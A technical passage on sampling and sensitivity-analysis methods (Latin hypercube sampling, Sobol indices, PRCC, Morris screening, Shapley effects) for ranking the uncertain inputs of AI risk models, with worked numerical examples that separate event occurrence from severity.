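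McKay and colleagues also tested the method on a computer model of a burst water pipe, built for research on reactor safety. The model had four uncertain inputs. They estimated the average pressure from 16 runs and repeated this 50 times. The standard deviation of the estimates was about a quarter as large with Latin hypercube sampling as with simple random sampling. Simple random sampling would need about 16 times as many runs to match that. They also tried dividing each input at its median and taking one run from each of the 16 combinations of halves, but this helped less. It guarantees only that half the values of each input are high and half are low, while a Latin hypercube sample divides each input into 16 slices. The finer division helps when a few inputs dominate the output and the analyst does not yet know which ones.

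Helton and Davis nonetheless see "little reason" to use Latin hypercube sampling when a model runs quickly. A computer can multiply ten numbers a million times in about a second, so for the simplest AI risk models an analyst can take a very large random sample instead. The method is more useful when each run is slow, for example because the model simulates many interacting organisations.

### Gaps between the inputs

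A Latin hypercube sample covers each input evenly but can cover combinations of inputs badly. The five runs in the example occupy only 5 of the 25 possible pairs of slices. Lin and Tang warn that a random shuffle can leave the runs close to a diagonal line, with low values of one input paired with low values of another and high values with high. An analyst then cannot tell which of the two inputs caused a change in the output.

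One remedy is to choose, from many possible Latin hypercube samples, the one whose closest two runs are farthest apart. Another is to build the sample from an orthogonal array, a table that balances the combinations of input values. In Lin and Tang's example with nine runs and four inputs, dividing the ranges of any two inputs into thirds gives nine boxes, each containing exactly one run. *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* presents a third option, partially stratified sampling, which spreads the runs evenly over the joint range of a few inputs that interact strongly.

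A Sobol sequence chooses the input values for each run by a fixed rule, so that later runs fill the gaps between earlier ones. (The Sobol indices, which rank inputs, are something different.) A Sobol sequence can cover combinations of inputs evenly as well as single inputs, so it can also reduce the error from interactions. It is less suited to models with very many inputs. Owen notes that some point sets of this general type are not especially even until the number of runs is around the square of the number of inputs, which would be about a hundred runs for ten inputs but a million for a thousand. Latin hypercube sampling still works with a thousand inputs. For a fast-running AI risk model with ten or twenty inputs, a Sobol sequence is probably at least as good as Latin hypercube sampling.

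### How to make inputs vary together

The shuffle treats the inputs as independent, which is wrong when they share a cause such as the attackers' skill. *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (Iman and Conover, 1982) describes a method for giving a sample any plausible set of rank correlations. A rank correlation is a correlation between the positions of the values when each input's values are sorted from lowest to highest, so it does not depend on the units or the shape of the distributions. The method changes only which values appear together in a run, so each input keeps its distribution and all its slices.

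Helton and Davis describe a version that replaces each rank with a score from a bell curve. The score for rank k is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability k/(N + 1). With five runs, the scores are −0.97, −0.43, 0, 0.43 and 0.97. If a and b are the scores of two uncorrelated inputs, and ρ is the correlation that the analyst wants, the computer calculates a new score for each run:

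c = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) × b

It then rearranges the values of the second input so that they have the same order as c. For a correlation of 0.8 in the five-run example, c is 0.8a + 0.6b, which gives −0.52, −0.93, 0, 0.93 and 0.52. The attempts are reordered from 800, 200, 600, 1,000 and 400 to 400, 200, 600, 1,000 and 800. The rank correlation between the two inputs rises from 0 to exactly 0.8. The average number of successful attacks rises from 11.7 to 16.6, even though no input value has changed, because the highest chance of success is now paired with 800 attempts instead of 400.

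With more inputs, the computer does the same thing with matrices, after correcting for any accidental correlation between the scores. Iman and Conover tested a version that used plain ranks as scores in an earlier report, *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980). For a target correlation of 0.75, they got an average of 0.72 with 15 runs and 0.74 with 100. In a radioactive waste model with 15 inputs and 100 runs, the largest error among the 105 pairs of inputs was 0.036. A random shuffle of 100 runs typically produces accidental correlations of around 0.1, so the method is useful even when the analyst wants the inputs to be uncorrelated.

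A rank correlation describes only the overall strength of the relationship between two inputs. Rearranging the values by bell-curve scores produces roughly a Gaussian copula, so an analyst who suspects that extreme values occur together needs a different method.

### Rare events

In a Latin hypercube sample of 500 runs, exactly five fall in the top 1% of any one input. The method does not guarantee similar coverage for combinations of inputs, and it does not concentrate runs on rare events. If a disaster requires three independent inputs to be in their top 10% at once, its probability is one in 1,000, and more than half of 500-run samples will probably contain no disaster.

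If an event has a probability of 1%, 500 runs yield about five events. Five are enough to estimate roughly how often the event happens, but too few to study its severity. The standard error of the average severity would be about 45% of the standard deviation of the severities, and nobody can reliably rank ten inputs with five data points. Collecting 100 events would take about 10,000 runs.

Importance sampling deals with this by taking too many runs from the dangerous part of the range and giving each one less weight. Suppose the analyst knows that the event occurs only in a region with 1% of the total probability. She could take 250 of the 500 runs from that region, with a weight of 0.01/250 each, and the other 250 from everywhere else, with a weight of 0.99/250 each. This would give her up to 250 events to study without distorting the overall averages. But she has to know where the dangerous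 region is and how probable it is. Helton and Davis point out that in large safety studies, fault trees and event trees provide this information.

### The two-loop design

Many of these wasted runs come from treating chance events as inputs. If the sample includes a random draw for whether the event happens, most runs will contain no event, and the results will mix the effects of chance with those of lack of knowledge. The nested simulation described earlier avoids this if the analyst uses Latin hypercube sampling only for the epistemic inputs in the outer loop. For each set of values, the inner loop calculates the probability of the event and its average severity if it happens.

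When the model is simple enough, the inner loop needs no simulation. In the earlier loss-of-control example, one multiplication gives the probability of losing control and another gives the chance that the worst consequence follows. If the analyst draws 500 sets of values for the inputs and does both multiplications for each set, she gets 500 results for occurrence and 500 for severity. If she instead simulated one random future for each set, and the probability of losing control averaged 2%, she would see about ten events.

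Some models, such as those in which failures spread through a network, have no simple formula, so the inner loop must simulate chance events many times. Too few repetitions add noise that can obscure the effects of the inputs. For an event with a probability of 2%, an inner loop of 1,000 repetitions estimates that probability with a standard error of 22% of its value. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 20,000 repetitions, or ten million in total for 500 outer draws. A Latin hypercube sample can save a lot of computing time here because the analyst may need fewer outer draws.

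Helton and Davis illustrate the design with a 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The assessment had 57 uncertain inputs. Its analysts used Latin hypercube sampling to draw three separate samples, each with 100 sets of values. For each set, they calculated a curve showing the probability of releasing more than any given amount of radioactivity over 10,000 years, which gave 300 risk curves in total.

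### How many runs are enough?

Repeating the whole sample is also the standard way to check whether N is large enough. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the runs are independent, but the runs in a Latin hypercube sample are not, since no two of them can share a slice. Helton and Davis recommend a procedure by Iman in which the analyst generates R separate samples of N runs each and calculates the quantity of interest, T, from each one. The standard error of the average of these estimates, T̄, is:

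SE = √( Σ(T_r − T̄)² / (R(R − 1)) )

The 95% confidence interval is T̄ ± t × SE, where t comes from Student's t-distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose three samples give expected losses of $11.7 million, $13.4 million and $12.8 million. The average is $12.6 million, the standard error is $0.5 million and t is 4.3, so the interval runs from about $10.5 million to $14.8 million. If this is too wide, the analyst can increase N or add more samples. Adding samples also narrows the interval by reducing t, which falls to 2.26 with ten samples.

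A sample large enough to estimate an average may still be too small to rank the inputs, so the analyst should also rank them separately in each sample. If the top three inputs keep their order in every sample, N is probably large enough to rank them, even if the unimportant inputs change places. Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, compare rankings using Savage scores, which give the most weight to the most influential inputs and would also suit this check. The analyst should run this check separately for occurrence and severity, because one ranking may stabilize at a much smaller N than the other.

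Adding runs to an existing Latin hypercube sample is awkward, because a larger N requires narrower slices. Sallaberry, Helton and Hora (2006), in *Extension of Latin Hypercube Samples*, show how to enlarge a sample without discarding the runs already done. Putting a confidence level on a percentile of the output, such as the loss that only 5% of futures exceed, is also harder than with simple random sampling. Grabaskas, Denning and colleagues (2012), in *The use of latin hypercube sampling for the efficient estimation of confidence intervals*, report that this difficulty had discouraged use of the method in regulatory analyses, and they test a newer technique that makes such confidence levels possible.

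If experts later revise a distribution, the analyst may not have to run the model again. Helton and Davis describe another method by Iman and Conover, which keeps the old outputs and reweights each run according to how probable its input values are under the revised distribution. This works only if the range stays the same. An analyst who wants to test whether an expert's range was too narrow has to do new runs, because the old sample contains no values outside it.

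## Which statistics rank the inputs?

A set of model runs gives a table of inputs and outputs. Several statistics can rank the inputs from that table, and their rankings can disagree because they define an input's "effect" differently. The earlier ransomware example is convenient for comparing them. Its expected loss is the product of the number of criminal groups (20 to 100), the attempts per group (fixed at four), the chance of success (0.02 to 0.2) and the cost per attack ($100,000 to $10 million). The three uncertain inputs are independent and have log-uniform distributions.

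### Moving one input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest method. The analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one input to its lowest and highest values, records the output each time, and resets that input before moving the next. Ten inputs need only 21 runs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that many explored the possible input values inadequately, often because they used this method.

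*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that varying one input at a time is inefficient. If each input's range has length 1, the possible combinations of values form a cube, with the central values in the middle. Every point reached by moving a single input from its central value lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25%, so the method leaves more than 99.75% of the cube unexplored, including the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the largest harm occurs at such combinations.

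One-at-a-time analysis also misses interactions. In the ransomware example, raising the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.2 adds 14 successful attacks a year if there are 20 groups, but 72 if there are 100. The analysis gives only the figure for the central number of groups. It can also miss an input's effect entirely. If an attack causes harm only when two monitors both fail, and both work at their central settings, changing either setting alone has no effect, so both appear irrelevant.

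The choice of starting point can distort the ranking too. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, use a demonstration model, Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, whose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. With every input starting at 0.1, a 10% increase in X₄ raises the output by 8.33%, while the same increase in X₁ raises it by only 1.75%. Over the whole range, X₁ matters slightly more than X₄, accounting for 40% of the output's variance compared with 38%.

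Saltelli and colleagues suggest that the method remains popular because its results are easy to interpret and the model is less likely to crash near familiar values. They also suggest that an honest global analysis may produce a range of outcomes too wide for the people who commissioned it.

### Partial rank correlation

The partial rank correlation coefficient (PRCC) is the correlation between the ranks of an input and of the output after the analyst has removed the effects of the other inputs. The calculation has three steps:

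1. Replace every value with its rank, from lowest to highest.
2. Use linear regression to predict the ranks of the input from the ranks of all the other inputs. Predict the ranks of the output in the same way. Keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted ranks.
3. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals.

As a formula, with r for a rank and r̂ for its prediction:

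PRCC_j = corr(r_j − r̂_j, r_Y − r̂_Y)

The table applies this to the number of attempts in the five Latin hypercube runs from the previous section. Five runs are far too few in practice but enough to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Rank of chance of success | Rank of attempts | Rank of successful attacks | Residual of attempts | Residual of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
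| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.69, which is the PRCC for attempts. Without step 2, the rank correlation would be only 0.3, because differences in the chance of success partly hide the effect of attempts.

The values must be ranked before the regressions are run, because ranking afterwards gives different results when the relationship is curved. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a genetics paper, replaced an earlier analysis that ran the regressions on the raw values and then ranked the residuals.

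PRCC needs no special sampling plan and no extra runs, so an analyst can calculate it from any existing sample that has many more runs than inputs. However, it assumes that the relationship is monotonic. Suppose that a monitoring system raises an alarm when a suspicion score exceeds a threshold x. If the threshold is too low, false alarms overwhelm the staff, and if it is too high, attacks go unnoticed. Let the probability of missing an attack be:

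0.1 + 2(x − 0.5)² + 0.1z

Here z is staff workload, and both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold accounts for 96% of the variance, but its PRCC is zero in a large sample because the falling half of the U-shaped curve cancels the rising half. Workload accounts for 4% of the variance but has a PRCC of 0.23, so an analyst who relied on PRCC would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

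A scatterplot of each input against the output usually reveals a relationship that is not monotonic. *Epithelial stratification shapes infection dynamics*, which calculated partial rank correlation coefficients (PRCCs) from 1,000 Latin hypercube runs of a disease model, checked every input and shortened the range of any whose relationship with the output was not monotonic. This satisfies the PRCC's assumption of monotonicity, but the ranking then no longer covers all the values the analyst originally considered plausible. For models that are neither linear nor monotonic, *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) recommends Sobol indices instead.

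PRCC measures how consistently the output rises or falls with an input, and a small effect can be very consistent. The disease paper instead interprets it as the strength of an effect, from 0 for none to 1 for very strong. In a large sample from the ransomware example, the PRCCs are 0.92 for the number of groups, 0.96 for the chance of success and 0.99 for the cost per attack. They rank the inputs correctly but make them look almost equally important, although their contributions to the variance differ more widely.

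### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure those contributions. The first-order index covers the effect of an input alone. The analyst holds the input at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values. The index is the variance of these averages as a share of the output's variance:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Saltelli and colleagues interpret it as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst could fix the input. It is therefore a natural guide to which input to research first. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. With X_∼i standing for all the inputs except i, it is:

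T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_∼i]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except i. When it is zero, the analyst can fix the input at any value without changing the result. These are the exact indices for the ransomware example, next to the PRCCs:

| Input | PRCC | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
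| Chance of success | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Cost per attack | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.66, and interactions account for the rest of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.38 because each interaction counts once for every input involved in it.

Pick-freeze is the standard way to estimate both kinds of index. The analyst draws two independent samples, A and B, of N runs each. For each input i, she copies A, replaces only the values of input i with those from B, and runs the model on the copy. Any difference in output between a run in A and its counterpart in the copy is due to input i. The average squared difference, divided by twice the output's variance, estimates T_i. With k inputs, the procedure takes N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for ten inputs and an N of 1,000. A model that multiplies ten numbers can do this many runs quickly, but a model that takes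 an hour per run would need 500 days to do them one after another.

For slow models, the analyst can fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculate the indices from it. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) tested this on a ten-input model of how materials respond to stress. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave practically the same indices as a direct method with two million runs. The direct method was unreliable with 1,000 runs and needed tens of thousands to outperform the emulator.

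Sobol indices have two weaknesses that matter for AI risk models. The usual formulas assume independent inputs, and variance can depend heavily on a few extreme results. If the analyst uses the logarithm of expected loss as the output instead of dollars, the first-order index of cost rises from 0.45 to 0.73 and all the interactions disappear. Both versions are correct, but the dollar version describes uncertainty in dollars, most of it from the worst combinations of inputs, while the logarithmic version describes uncertainty about the order of magnitude. The PRCCs are the same either way, since taking logarithms does not change the ranks. If the severity distribution is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, the index for dollars does not exist, and estimates of it will vary widely from sample to sample.

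### Morris screening

The Morris method is a cheap way to find out which inputs an analyst can ignore. It changes one input at a time, like the method criticised above, but from many different starting points. Each change gives an "elementary effect":

EE_i = [f(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_i, …, x_k)] / Δ

Here f is the model and Δ is a fixed step, as a fraction of the input's range. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each input once in random order, and repeats the process from r starting points. This takes r(k + 1) runs. A large average effect means that the input matters. If the effects are widely spread, the input's effect depends on the starting point, either through interactions with other inputs or because the effect is curved, and this method cannot be used to distinguish the two.

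With only 44 runs, Francom and Nachtsheim correctly identified the input with the largest effect in their materials model and found weaker signs of the second and third most important inputs. The results do not measure each input's share of the variance, and four starting points can easily miss an effect that occurs only in one corner of the input space.

The plain average can also mislead, because positive and negative effects can cancel. In the monitoring example, a step of two-thirds moves the alarm threshold either from 0 to 2/3 or from 1/3 to 1. The effects, −0.67 and +0.67, average to zero, while the effect of workload is always 0.1. Averaging the absolute values of the effects prevents the cancellation and ranks the threshold first.

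### Comparing whole distributions

Variance is only one way to summarise uncertainty. Distribution-based measures compare the output's whole distribution with its distribution when one input is fixed. One of them, Borgonovo's delta, is half the average area between the two probability density curves:

δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ |f_Y(y) − f_Y|Xi(y)| dy ]

This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the output is independent of the input. It can be used when the inputs depend on each other, and taking the logarithm of the output does not change it.

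PAWN uses cumulative distributions, which are easier to estimate. The analyst divides the range of an input into, say, ten intervals, finds the largest vertical gap between the output's overall cumulative curve and its curve for each interval, and takes the largest of the ten gaps:

PAWN_i = max over intervals I of max over y of |F_Y(y) − F_Y|Xi∈I(y)|

Both measures can use an existing sample. Their rankings can differ from those of Sobol indices without either being wrong. Lo Piano and colleagues found this in a model of river flow, where delta ranked higher an input that shifted most of the output distribution, while the total Sobol index ranked higher an input with more influence on a long tail of very poor results. An analyst who cares mainly about catastrophes would probably want the Sobol ranking.

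A weakness of PAWN is that it depends on the single interval with the largest gap. In the same model, with 50,000 runs, two inputs both scored 0.53 on PAWN, although their total Sobol indices were 0.24 and 0.70.

### Shapley effects for dependent inputs

Shapley effects, which come from game theory, offer one way to divide the variance between dependent inputs. Imagine that the analyst learns the true values of the inputs one by one, in random order. The Shapley effect of an input is the average increase in the share of variance explained at the moment when she learns it:

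Sh_i = (1/k) Σ_u [v(u ∪ i) − v(u)] / C(k − 1, |u|)

The sum covers every set u of inputs that excludes i, |u| is the number of inputs in the set, and C(k − 1, |u|) counts the sets of that size. The function v(u) = Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y) is the share of Y's variance that the set explains. The effects always add up to 1. With independent inputs, each effect lies between the first-order and total Sobol indices. In the ransomware example, the effects are 0.14 for groups, 0.25 for the chance of success and 0.60 for cost.

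Ten inputs have 1,024 possible sets, so calculating Shapley effects usually requires a fast model or an emulator. Shapley effects can also mislead an analyst who is looking for causes. Suppose that the output is proportional to the attackers' skill, and that their funding has no effect in the model but has a correlation of 0.8 with skill. If both are normally distributed, skill gets a Shapley effect of 0.68 and funding gets 0.32. Giving funding a share makes sense if the aim is to reduce uncertainty, because learning about the attackers' funding would reveal something about their skill. But cutting the funding would not reduce the modelled harm.

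### Several indices from one sample

Pick-freeze requires specially designed runs, which is inconvenient if the analyst has already run a slow model. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, estimate first-order Sobol indices from an ordinary random sample. They sort the runs by the value of one input and pair each run with the next one, the last with the first. The two runs in a pair have almost the same value of that input but unrelated values of the others, so they imitate a pick-freeze pair. If Y_N(j) is the output of the run that follows run j in the sorted order, and Ȳ is the average output, the estimate is:

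S_i ≈ [ (1/n) Σ Y_j Y_N(j) − Ȳ² ] / [ (1/n) Σ Y_j² − Ȳ² ]

To analyse another input, the analyst sorts the same runs again. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of a model with 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs. Pick-freeze would leave a sample of only ten for each index, while the sorting method can use all 1,000 runs for every index. The same runs also provide distribution-based Cramér–von Mises indices. The method gives first-order indices, so the analyst still needs another way to measure interactions.

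An emulator fitted to the same sample can provide total indices. Lo Piano and colleagues compared several such single-sample methods on 512 randomly generated test models, using 40 to 1,600 runs for each. They used Savage scores, described earlier, to measure how well each ranking agreed with the one from accurate total Sobol indices, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median was 0.98 for a polynomial emulator and 0.95 for PAWN, but the emulator scored below 0.8 on at least a tenth of the models. In separate tests, its estimates were poor for a product of eight inputs with V-shaped effects. Many misuse models are also products, though usually smoother ones, so analysts should check the emulator's predictions against runs left out of the fit.

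Methods that compare one input at a time with the output cannot detect some interactions. If Y is the fractional part of X₁ + X₂, and both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the distribution of Y is the same for every value of X₁. A scatterplot of Y against either input shows only noise, yet each input has a total Sobol index of 1. Such a relationship is unlikely in an AI risk model, but it shows that an input can matter even when its scatterplot shows no pattern.

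The choice of statistic may matter less in practice than the choice of input ranges. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) applied various methods to three simulation models of differing complexity. The methods generally ranked the inputs similarly, as judged by Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings. The input ranges were particularly important for every method. Francom and Nachtsheim found somewhat less agreement, with delta and the Sobol indices ranking the same input first but different inputs second.

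### Yes-or-no outputs

Rank correlation can understate an input's importance when the model's output is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that an event happens exactly when one input is in the top 1% of its range. That input completely determines the event, but its rank correlation with the output is only 0.17. In general, the correlation in such a case is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the event, so it falls to 0.05 when p is 0.1%. An analyst who treats any correlation below 0.2 as weak would discard the only input that affects the event.

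Chance weakens the relationship further. Suppose that an input sets the probability of losing control of an AI system, distributed log-uniformly between 0.2% and 20%, and the computer then draws at random whether the event happens. The input's first-order index for the yes-or-no output is only 0.06, because nearly all the variance comes from the random draw, which no research could reduce. If the output is the computed probability instead, the index is 1. The probability is therefore the better output to analyse, or its logarithm if it ranges over several orders of magnitude. When the model has no formula for the probability, the inner loop described in the previous section can estimate it.

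Some outputs are yes or no, such as whether the loss exceeds $1 billion for a given set of inputs. Gamboa and colleagues show that pick-freeze works for these outputs too. An input's first-order index is the variance of the event's probability given that input, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the event's overall probability. First-order indices can be very small if the event requires several things to go wrong together. For example, if an event happens only when three independent inputs are all in their top 10%, each input has a first-order index of 0.009 and a total index of 0.90. An analyst should therefore rank the inputs of a rare event by their total indices.

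### Is the ranking reliable?

A bootstrap shows how much a ranking depends on the particular runs in the sample. The analyst draws N runs at random from the original N, allowing repeats, recalculates the statistic for each input, and ranks the inputs again. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each input form its confidence interval. If cost per attack ranks first in 990 of the 1,000 repetitions, that ranking is stable. If two inputs swap places in a third of them, the analyst should report a tie.

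A bootstrap should repeat every step of the analysis on each resample. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* repeats the ranking, the regressions and the correlation in each of its 10,000 resamples. One of its analyses, which had only 24 data points and some redundant variables, produced no valid resamples. For pick-freeze, the analyst must resample each run together with its modified copies. For Latin hypercube samples, repeating the whole sample, as described earlier, is a better check than a bootstrap.

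The ranking of inputs can stabilize before their sensitivity indices are estimated precisely. In one analysis, Lo Piano and colleagues reached a stable ranking with 28,672 evaluations, although some confidence intervals were still up to 0.18 wide. A bootstrap measures only sampling error, so it can't detect a badly chosen input range or a missing input.

The other check is a dummy input, an extra column of random numbers that the model does not use. Its true effect is zero, so any score it gets is noise. With 500 runs, the PRCC of a dummy will usually fall between −0.09 and 0.09, and the analyst should not interpret real inputs whose scores fall in that range. PAWN has a higher noise level, because the largest of several gaps is never exactly zero. In the tests by Lo Piano and colleagues, with 512 runs, an input with no effect scored between about 0.12 and 0.18 on average. With a cut-off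 of 0.10 or lower, PAWN therefore wrongly classed at least 83% of the unimportant inputs as important in the benchmark tests.

One dummy input can score unusually high or low by luck, so it is better to use a hundred and take the score that only five of them exceed as the threshold. Dummies need no extra model runs when the statistic uses an existing sample. However, they are useless for checking the pick-freeze estimate of the total index. Changing an input that the model ignores doesn't change the output, so the estimate for a dummy is always zero, even with a small sample.

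Most published AI risk models multiply no more than a few dozen numbers and run almost instantly. Total Sobol indices are a good default for these models, calculated once for the output and once for its logarithm. The table lists the alternatives and the approximate number of model runs each needs for ten inputs.

| Model or data | Suitable measure | Runs for ten inputs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
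| Fast model, independent inputs | First-order and total Sobol indices by pick-freeze | 12,000 or more | A few extreme runs can dominate the variance |
| Slow model, smooth response | Sobol indices from an emulator | 500 to 1,000 | The emulator may fit badly |
| Very slow model, many inputs | Morris screening | 44 to 200 | It cannot separate interactions from curvature |
| Existing sample, monotonic effects | PRCC | No new runs | It measures consistency, not size |
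| Existing sample, curved or U-shaped effects | First-order Sobol indices by sorting | No new runs | It leaves out interactions |
| Skewed output, interest in the whole distribution | Delta or PAWN | No new runs | Inputs with no effect score above zero |
| Dependent inputs | Shapley effects | 500 to 1,000, with an emulator | An input with no effect can get credit through correlation |
| Rare event with random chance in the model | Any suitable measure above, applied to the computed probability | As above | Too few inner-loop repetitions add noise |
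| Rare event fully determined by the inputs | Total Sobol indices | Well over 12,000 | First-order indices can be close to zero for vital inputs |

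## Which inputs decide whether an event happens, and which decide its size?

Each of these statistics ranks the inputs for one output. To rank them separately for occurrence and severity, the analyst must calculate the two as separate outputs of the same runs. This takes almost no extra computing time. The main danger is the tempting shortcut of studying severity only in the runs where an event happened.

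### Three outputs from every run

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw N sets of values for the uncertain inputs, for example by Latin hypercube sampling.
2. For each set, calculate F, the frequency of events per year.
3. For the same set, calculate M, the average severity of an event, assuming that one has happened.
4. Multiply the two to get the expected loss, F × M.
5. Rank the inputs three times: for F, for M and for F × M.

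In the earlier misuse formula, M is the harm per success and F is the product of the other three factors. In a loss-of-control model, F is usually the probability that the event happens by a certain date instead of a frequency. Both F and M are averages over chance variation, so each set of inputs gives one value of F and one of M, however unlikely the event is.

Before running the model, the analyst should note which inputs appear in the equation for F, which in the equation for M, and which in both. If the inputs are independent, one that appears only in the equation for F cannot affect M, so any score it gets in the severity ranking is noise. It therefore serves as a dummy input, and the analyst does not need to add one.

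### A worked illustration

The following model is invented. It has four independent inputs: the number of attackers (A), AI capability (C), the strength of defences (D) and exposure (S), meaning how much an attack can reach. Each has a standard normal distribution, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above the centre of its range. The equations are:

ln F = 0.8A + 1.0C − 0.6D + constant

ln M = 0.5C + 1.5S + constant

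Raising AI capability by one standard deviation multiplies the frequency of attacks by e^1.0, or 2.7, and the severity of each attack by e^0.5, or 1.6. Adding the equations gives the logarithm of expected loss:

ln(F × M) = 0.8A + 1.5C − 0.6D + 1.5S + constant

The variance of each logarithm is the sum of the squared coefficients. For ln F this is 0.64 + 1.00 + 0.36 = 2.00, and capability accounts for 1.00 of it, or 50%. The other shares follow in the same way:

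| Input | Share of variance of ln F (occurrence) | Share of variance of ln M (severity) | Share of variance of ln(F × M) (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers (A) | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| AI capability (C) | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| Defence (D) | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| Exposure (S) | 0% | 90% | 41% |

AI capability and exposure tie for first place in the expected loss ranking (last column), but that ranking doesn't show how their effects differ. Capability mainly affects whether an attack happens and has only a small effect on how bad it is, while exposure affects only how bad it is.

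### Shared inputs

AI capability is a shared input because it affects both occurrence and severity. It contributes 1.00 to the variance of ln F, 0.25 to the variance of ln M and 2.25 to the variance of ln(F × M). The last figure exceeds the sum of the first two by 1.00 because the two effects occur together (2 × 1.0 × 0.5). The separate rankings therefore omit almost half of capability's contribution to expected loss, so the third ranking is worth calculating.

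When frequency and severity share an input, multiplying their averages also gives the wrong expected loss. If both constants are zero and M is in millions of dollars, the average frequency is 2.7 attacks a year and the average severity is $3.5 million. Their product is $9.5 million, but the average expected loss is $15.6 million, or 1.65 times as much. The product is too low because capable AI makes attacks both more frequent and larger, so futures with many attacks tend to have large ones. The factor of 1.65 is e^0.5, where 0.5 is the covariance between ln F and ln M.

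The two effects can also work in opposite directions. If better AI mostly lets unskilled criminals make many small attacks, the coefficient of C in the severity equation might be −1.0 instead of 0.5. Capability would then account for 50% of the variance of ln F, 31% of the variance of ln M and none of the variance of ln(F × M). Ranking inputs by expected loss alone would put capability last, although it would still be the most important input for occurrence.

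Sometimes an input appears to affect both F and M only because the model combines several kinds of event. In the earlier examples, ten ransomware attacks a year cost $1 million each and one grid attack in 100 years costs $1 billion, so the average severity is $2.0 million per event. If better defences halve the number of ransomware attacks, the average rises to $3.0 million even though no individual attack has become worse, because the grid attack now makes up a larger share of the events. The analyst can avoid this by calculating F and M separately for each kind of event.

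### Logarithms or dollars

The shares in the table describe uncertainty about orders of magnitude. When expected loss is measured in dollars, the first-order indices are 3.5% each for capability and exposure, 0.4% for attackers and 0.2% for defence. They add up to about 7.5%, and interactions account for the rest. The total indices, which include interactions, are 90% each for capability and exposure, 47% for attackers and 30% for defence, so a low first-order index doesn't show that an input isn't worth researching. The order of the inputs is the same as on the logarithmic scale.

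The indices in dollars are also very hard to estimate from a sample here. About half the variance comes from results that only one run in 700,000 reaches. A pick-freeze analysis with 12,000 runs would almost certainly contain none of them, so its estimates would depend on which large losses it happened to include. Indices calculated on the logarithms do not have this problem. For models that multiply several very uncertain inputs, an analyst should start with the logarithmic ranking and treat sampled indices in dollars with suspicion.

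### The selection error

Many simulations produce a list of possible futures, most with no event and some with an event and a loss. An analyst who keeps only the futures with an event and looks for the inputs that go with large losses can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

In this invented example, AI capability is either high or low and defence is either weak or strong, each with even odds and independently of the other. The event happens if capability is high or defence is weak. Its severity is 10 if capability is high and 1 if capability is low.

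| AI capability | Defence | Does the event happen? | Severity if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | Yes | 10 |
| High | Strong | Yes | 10 |
| Low | Weak | Yes | 1 |
| Low | Strong | No | 1 |

Defence has no effect on severity, but weak defence appears to reduce it when we look only at the three combinations that produce an event. Their average severity is 5.5 with weak defence and 10 with strong defence, because strong defence stops every low-capability attack and leaves only the severe events.

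The underlying problem, as Raguet and Marrel (2018) point out in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, is that inputs that are independent overall usually become dependent when the analyst looks only at the cases of interest. In this example, high capability and weak defence are unrelated in the full table but have a correlation of −0.5 among the events.

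The analyst can correct this by calculating severity for every input set, including the last row, as if the event had happened. The average severity is then 5.5 with either weak or strong defence, which correctly shows that defence has no effect on severity. Strong defence does reduce the other two outputs, lowering the chance of an event from 100% to 50% and the expected loss from 5.5 to 5. In a simulation, the analyst can force the event to happen, for example by starting every run with the attackers already inside the network, and then record the damage.

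Raguet and Marrel also describe a "hybrid" method that keeps all the runs but replaces the output of each run without an event with the average output of the runs with one. The replaced runs then add nothing to the variance, and the inputs stay independent. This only partly solves the problem. In the example, the average severity among events is 7, so the last row gets a 7. Defence's first-order index should be zero, but it is 0.17 with this method and 0.25 when the analyst uses only the events.

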